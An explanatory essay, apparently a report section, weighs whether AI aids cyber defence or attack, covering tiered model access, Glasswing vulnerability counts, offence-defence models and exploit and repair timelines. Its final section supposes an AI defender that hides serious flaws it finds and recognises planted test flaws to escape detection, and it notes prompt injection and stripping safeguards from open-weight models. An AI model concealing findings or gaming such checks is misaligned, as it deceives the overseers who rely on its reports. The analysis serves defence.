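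Measured by money, AI is probably being used mainly for defence, since businesses spend heavily on protecting themselves. But spending is a poor measure of effort now that serious flaws are so cheap to find. Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and follows security as a hobby, told a reporter that he had spent about $5,000 on AI to find several exploitable flaws. One of them, which the model found in two hours, could have let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it and the developers fixed it.

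### Who gets the best models

The best evidence that AI is being used mainly for defence concerns who gets access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than releasing it to the public. These were launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

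In October, Anthropic replaced these arrangements with three levels of access. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second adds authorised penetration testing. The third, for a small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight control. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 handled a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks:

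| User's access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No approval | 50 |
| Defensive work | 46 |
| Penetration testing | 0 |

The model completed 34 of the tasks with nothing blocked, the same number as with no safeguards. So the controls make a real difference, but they also keep some powerful tools from people approved for defence.

OpenAI has a similar system, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The ordinary model refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit and a vulnerable program to test it on, but won't run it against a live website. Only the most permissive version, for specialised teams, will do that.

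These restrictions slow down ordinary criminals, but attackers can get around them. They can steal an approved user's account or lie to get their own. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz joined OpenAI's programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Semafor puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Defenders therefore keep their lead only until the next group of models catches up, and only those who use that time benefit from it.

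Justicz also thought OpenAI had recently made its model worse at finding flaws. Some security professionals complain that they must use restricted models while criminals use unrestricted ones. Tightening access keeps out some attackers and some defenders, and nobody has published figures on how many of each.

The restrictions also favour governments, which carry out both attacks and defence. The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which summarises the report, says the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in active operations.

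Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Two months later, a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency also takes part in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. Outsiders cannot tell how much it uses AI for attack and how much for defence.

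Most of the organisations approved to use the best publicly known models are defenders. But this is a poor guide to how the models are used when one of those organisations is an intelligence agency, which may use them for attack as well as defence.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The clearest results come from the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the systems found 54 and correctly patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and produced patches for 11.

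One of the few examples of AI apparently preventing an attack involves Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws. In July 2025 Google said its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Big Sleep found the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone could use it. The next month Google announced that the agent had reported its first 20 flaws in open-source software.

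The numbers for 2026 are far larger, but different programmes count different things.

| Programme | Flaws reported as found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's open-source scans | about 134,500 | more than 9,300 |
| Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software | 37,966 | 217 |
| OpenAI's work on 41 open-source projects | 858 | 143 accepted |

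The second row comes mostly from a survey of 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Partners found 129,000 of these flaws between April and July, and Anthropic rates more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical severity. It expects the true number to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this because the partners have published little about their own code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people simply to trust it.

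They can check the ledger, as Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has done since it appeared. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls 217 fixes from nearly 38,000 findings a "staggering failure". Between September and November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number appears to include every flaw the models suspected, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. The smaller number is probably too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and the company's own dashboard already listed 421 fixes by the time of Garrity's (2026) September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

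VulnCheck also interpreted a rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But the dashboard's glossary (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the rise suggests poor record-keeping more than discovery by others.

Some of Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers reports that no person had checked. By November, the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, had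 rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. They were still assessing the other nine.

Even by a generous count, defenders have fixed only a small share of the flaws AI has found. The systems in DARPA's competition did much better because their patches only had to pass the competition's tests. In real software, somebody has to confirm the flaw, check that the patch doesn't break anything and release it, and many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers for all of this. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

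Companies that own the code can move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenAI now offers agents for the slow work that follows a bug report. One investigates the flaw and prepares a patch for engineers to review, and another tests whether the patch stops the attack (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026)). Engineers are still needed because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

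Fixing a flaw also doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This may be because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or because most of the flaws were never much use to an attacker. The rate is low for other flaws too. The US government lists only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 as known to be exploited. Neither count includes attacks that nobody has noticed.

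The number of successful attacks has not fallen. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. We don't know how many of them involved AI, or how many more there would have been without the fixes. The evidence supports the claim that AI finds and fixes many flaws for defenders, but it doesn't yet show that AI has prevented more harm than it has caused.

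PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how difficult that comparison is. Its developers had known about a flaw since 2024 but couldn't see how anyone would exploit it or how to fix it. In July 2026 they invited the security firm Calif to examine PHP with OpenAI's models. Within two weeks, a Calif researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found a way to exploit the flaw, which could let an attacker take over a server without a password. OpenAI, PHP's developers and other companies then spent two months preparing fixes for this flaw and a related one.

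OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents this as a success for defence, and it probably was, since the security company Wiz found both flaws independently and an attacker might have found them too. But Tom's Hardware points out that the flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. Within days of the fixes' release on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most didn't work, but defenders had to check them all. Websites running PHP 8.1 or older will get no official fix, so their owners must upgrade or remain exposed to a publicly known flaw.

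## Does AI help the defender more than the attacker?

Even if far more people use AI for cyber defence than for attack, it could still help attackers more. Suppose 999 schools use AI to look for flaws in their own networks, while one criminal uses it to find a flaw in a program that all of them run. The criminal can then break into the network of every school that hasn't installed a fix.

A better measure is the offence-defence balance, which compares what the two sides must spend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then examines how AI might change each one. It finds no single answer. Lohn's shorter brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), explains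 why. If AI made every task cheaper, defenders might gain because they currently spend much more than attackers, but attackers might use their savings to attack more often.

### Why attackers may gain first

The balance can shift even if both sides just do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good, because invaders go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

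They expect something similar with software. In their model, a program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N usable ones. For a program with 100 flaws:

```
each side finds 10:     10 × 90/100 =  9 usable flaws
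each side finds 50:     50 × 50/100 = 25
each side finds 90:     90 × 10/100 =  9
each side finds 100:   100 ×  0/100 =  0
```

If a system has 100 flaws and both sides search equally well, more searching at first helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After each side has found half, more searching helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to miss. Once the defender has found and fixed all 100, even an attacker with far greater resources has none to exploit.

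The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain, and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found much the same pattern. But they expect AI to favour defence decisively in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

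That condition is hard to meet. Suppose developers add 40 flaws a year to a program, and defenders fix 80% of all the flaws in it at the end of each year. The number of flaws never reaches zero. It settles at 50 before each round of fixes and 10 after. Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code to protect. Fixes can also contain mistakes.

The assumption that discoveries are unrelated may be too pessimistic. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so looking for them achieves little. The most thorough study available to Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that rediscovery was rare, but it examined flaws that people had found with older methods.

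### How long a flaw stays open

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In reality somebody has to repair it, and the attacker may find it in the meantime. A second simple model includes that delay:

```
exposed time = defender's discovery time + repair time − attacker's discovery time
```

All times are in days, and discovery times are measured from the software's release. A negative result counts as zero. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model.

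| Situation | Defender finds flaw | Repair | Attacker finds flaw | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| AI speeds up both searches | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| AI also speeds up repair | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Only the defender has the AI | 1 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Defender fixes the flaw before release | – | – | – | 0 |
| Nobody can update the device for ten years | 1 | 3,650 | 1 | 3,650 |

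In the second row, AI helps the defender find the flaw 79 days sooner, but the exposed time rises from 40 days to 60 because AI helps the attacker even more, and the attacker now knows about the flaw throughout the repair. When both sides find flaws at almost the same time, the exposed time is the repair time, so speeding up repair matters more than speeding up discovery further.

The fourth row is the case for giving defenders early access to new models, but it omits that attackers can learn where a flaw was from the published fix, as Google's discovery of exploit_agent illustrated. Suppose the developers release their fix on day 61, an attacker turns it into an exploit by day 62, and a school installs the fix on day 91. The school is exposed for 29 days to an attacker who would not otherwise have found the flaw until day 100.

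The last two rows are why AI may help new software and harm old devices. A browser maker can search each version for flaws before releasing it and update most users within days. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects developers to build such searches into their work and, after a risky transition, produce code that is harder to exploit than ever. deSouza runs Google's security products business. The forecast is plausible for maintained software, but a search before release removes only the flaws that the defender's current model can find, and an attacker with a better model next year may find more.

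When a manufacturer stops issuing updates for a router, defenders who find flaws in it can't get them patched, while attackers can still exploit the flaws they find. The lack of updates also slows the replacement of old encryption in such devices.

### How quickly attackers move

Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws vary widely. The Zero-Day Clock, a website backed by many security companies, reports that the average time from discovery to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*). VulnCheck, which measures from a flaw's publication to the first known exploitation, reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

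The two sources even disagree about the direction of one trend. The Zero-Day Clock reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before public disclosure rose from 31% to 73% in five years. VulnCheck reports that it fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026, although its figure also includes flaws first exploited on the day of disclosure.

Part of the difference probably comes from flaws that attackers are slow to exploit. The Zero-Day Clock appears to group flaws by the year they became public and includes only those that attackers have exploited. A flaw published in June 2026 that nobody exploits until 2028 is missing from today's figures, while the figures for 2021 already include about five years of such cases. The average time to exploitation for the latest year will therefore look too short. VulnCheck's smaller decline is more believable, though it also covers only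 exploited flaws.

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are disclosed. Google's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), show that monthly disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. Google still counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the average number of exploited flaws per month rose by about two thirds.

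Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, and thinks attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements. This matches the example of the school that installs a fix a month late. An AI agent built for defence found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of publication, and five more groups had within a week.

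On 31 August, somebody used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program. Its maker had disclosed two flaws in it four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents needed less than four hours to build a test system, write working exploits and break into their first victim. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

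Attackers may not even have to wait for a flaw to be announced. According to Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could locate an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source developers usually prepare fixes in private, but this protects users less if a rumour is enough to reveal the flaw. When news of the PHP flaws leaked in October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks 12 hours before the fix came out, according to Ezra and Zhang.

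### How quickly defenders repair

Some organisations are fixing vulnerabilities faster. The security-testing company Synack reports that its average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack's customers pay for regular testing, so they are probably quicker than most organisations. Still, 38 days is much longer than the four days between disclosure and attack in the print-management campaign.

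*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether discovery has outrun repair. It compares 13 American organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that could not use it. Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per organisation each month. Their own staff went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. High-impact flaws increased even more than the total, so the increase was not just in trivial bugs.

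Organisations with access to Mythos took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders. Before April, they had fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. Security teams for the main versions of Linux, which did not have access, also passed on fixes as quickly as before.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the participants, and the Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. When Mosk compared the participants with 26 large firms outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40%, though that test covered just the first two months.

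The share of participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number exploited did not change noticeably. The share can fall simply because companies disclose more flaws. If a company used to disclose 100 flaws, two of which attackers exploited, and now discloses 200 with the same two exploited, the share halves even though attackers exploit just as many flaws. Mosk therefore found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, but also no proof that they stopped an attack. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

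Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who had sharply criticised Glasswing for its few published fixes, also thought the evidence so far favoured defenders. In the report that Infosecurity Magazine describes, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws.

We can't tell from this whether defenders have passed the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, because nobody knows how many flaws exist. In September, disclosures by the Glasswing firms were still well above their earlier level, so there was no clear sign that the flaws were running out.

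### The queue of unfixed flaws

Mosk's repair times cover only disclosed flaws. The extra disclosures came to about 470 a month across all participants, while Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Most of those flaws had not yet been disclosed, and outsiders could not measure how long they would take to fix.

A queue like this can grow quickly once reports arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a small project receives 10 reports a week and its volunteers can check 12, so they keep up. If AI raises the number of reports to 40 a week, the backlog grows by 28 a week and passes 1,400 within a year. With twice as many volunteers, it would still grow by 16 a week.

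False and trivial reports use up the same volunteers' time. The developers of curl, for example, checked about four of Anthropic's reports for each real flaw. Reports are quicker to assess when they include a working test and a proposed fix. A defender's AI can also sort reports before a person sees them, but if the sorting is unreliable, it may discard an important one.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses queueing theory to study this problem and concludes that finding flaws and repairing them are separate bottlenecks. Defenders have to speed up both, because if they improve only repair, they eventually run out of known flaws to fix while the number of attackers keeps growing. Repair currently looks like the tighter bottleneck for open-source projects with few volunteers, while many smaller companies have probably not yet searched their own code at all.

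### Owning the network and going first

Defenders have some advantages that AI can strengthen. They have the source code, know what it is supposed to do and can change it. Lohn adds that they can design their networks to slow an intruder down, for example by limiting how fast data can leave or asking a person to confirm before anyone deletes important files. They can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder may have to work with small programs and brief messages to avoid setting off an alarm.

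The common saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time is true of breaking into a company with thousands of employees, any of whom might let an intruder in. Once inside, the intruder may have to get past several more defences, and the defender needs to notice the intruder only once along the way.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines such layers and finds that the relative speed of attack and detection matters more than the number of attacks. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an attacker must get through ten layers without being noticed:

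```
50% chance of passing each layer, 100 attacks:    9% chance of a break-in
50% chance of passing each layer, 200 attacks:   18%
60% chance of passing each layer, 100 attacks:   45%
```

Doubling the number of attacks doubles the risk, but slightly raising the attacker's chance of getting through each layer multiplies it by five. Cheap AI that only launches more attacks is therefore less dangerous to a well-defended network than AI that moves faster than the defender can react. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If a stolen administrator password opens all ten, they protect the network no better than a single layer would.

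Early access gives some defenders a head start. In tests that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57 on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, compared with 21 for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models. AISI found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. That lead is long enough for a repair that takes 60 days, but it is little help to the owner of a device that will stay in service for another ten years.

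The head start also depends on the model's supplier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the best AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that a supplier or government can withdraw that access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developing better models for defence may also speed up attacks.

Poorer organisations are likely to be in the worst position. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on both sides investing more, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many companies may not. If attackers get AI and a school's part-time technician does not, only the attackers gain. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, lists the rising cost of running the best models as another reason AI may favour attackers. A single attack or test can cost little, as AISI's results showed, but a school also needs someone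 to act on what the AI finds.

Large companies can help by protecting the software that everyone else uses. The benefits may also spread through independent researchers. Mosk found that those who had mainly studied the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Those companies still have to fix the flaws, and their customers have to install the fixes.

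### When the attacker has the better AI

In the models so far, defenders can eventually find whatever attackers can. A superintelligent attacker might find all 100 flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example. If the defender had found only 90, the attacker could use the other ten. More searching would help only if the defending AI could recognise those ten as flaws. If they belonged to a new class of flaw, as Spectre did in 2018, the defender might search for years without finding any of them.

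Defenders may not be able to make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. A defender with a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through AISI's Zero Energy network, might still miss a route that GPT-6 Astra would find. Defenders as a group have more money and computers than almost any attacker, but these resources help less when the task is beyond their models.

A defender with weaker AI would do better to reduce what the attacker can reach. Lohn thinks attackers would benefit most if AI rapidly discovered new flaws and attack methods, and recommends making large parts of important systems provably secure. Disconnecting machines also helps. Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions protects less, since a superintelligent attacker might persuade that person.

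The defender can also prepare to recover. A hospital with offline backups and staff who can work on paper may survive an attack it could not prevent. Lohn recommends keeping manual controls and practising for a sudden flood of new flaws, including by temporarily switching off critical systems. Recovery works much better against sabotage than against theft, because restoring a database does not take the stolen copy away from the attacker.

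### When the defending AI is untrustworthy

To match a very capable attacker, an organisation will be tempted to use the most capable AI it can get and give it wide access, since the AI may need to read all the source code, watch the whole network and change programs quickly. If the AI is hostile, the organisation has given an attacker the access of a senior administrator.

Nobody can yet confidently rule out that an AI defender would pursue aims its developers did not intend. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm in this way. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models still had limited abilities, and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Its main reason for agreeing would not apply to an AI defending against a superintelligent attacker, because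 that AI would need to be much more capable.

An AI defender's betrayal is hardest to catch when it finds a serious flaw and doesn't report it. If it does report a flaw, engineers can test the claim, and if it writes a fix, they can ask a different company's model to look for a hidden way in. An organisation can test for concealment by planting flaws that it knows the AI is able to find. If an AI conceals one flaw in ten at random, a test with 20 planted flaws has an 88% chance of catching it. But a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the planted flaws and report them all while still concealing others.

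An attacker can break in through an AI even if the AI has no bad aims. The attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page that the AI reads, which is called prompt injection, or exploit the software that runs the AI. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Most were disclosed in 2026, and half of those were in tools for coordinating AI agents. Lohn warns against giving one AI system too much information or control, because that makes it an especially valuable target. An AI that searches for flaws does not also need permission to install its own fixes.

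Such precautions lengthen the time a flaw stays open in the exposure model. If AI cuts the repair time to five days but people need another 20 to check its work, the flaw stays open for 25 days. Machine-checked proofs could shorten the checking, but only for requirements that somebody has written down correctly.
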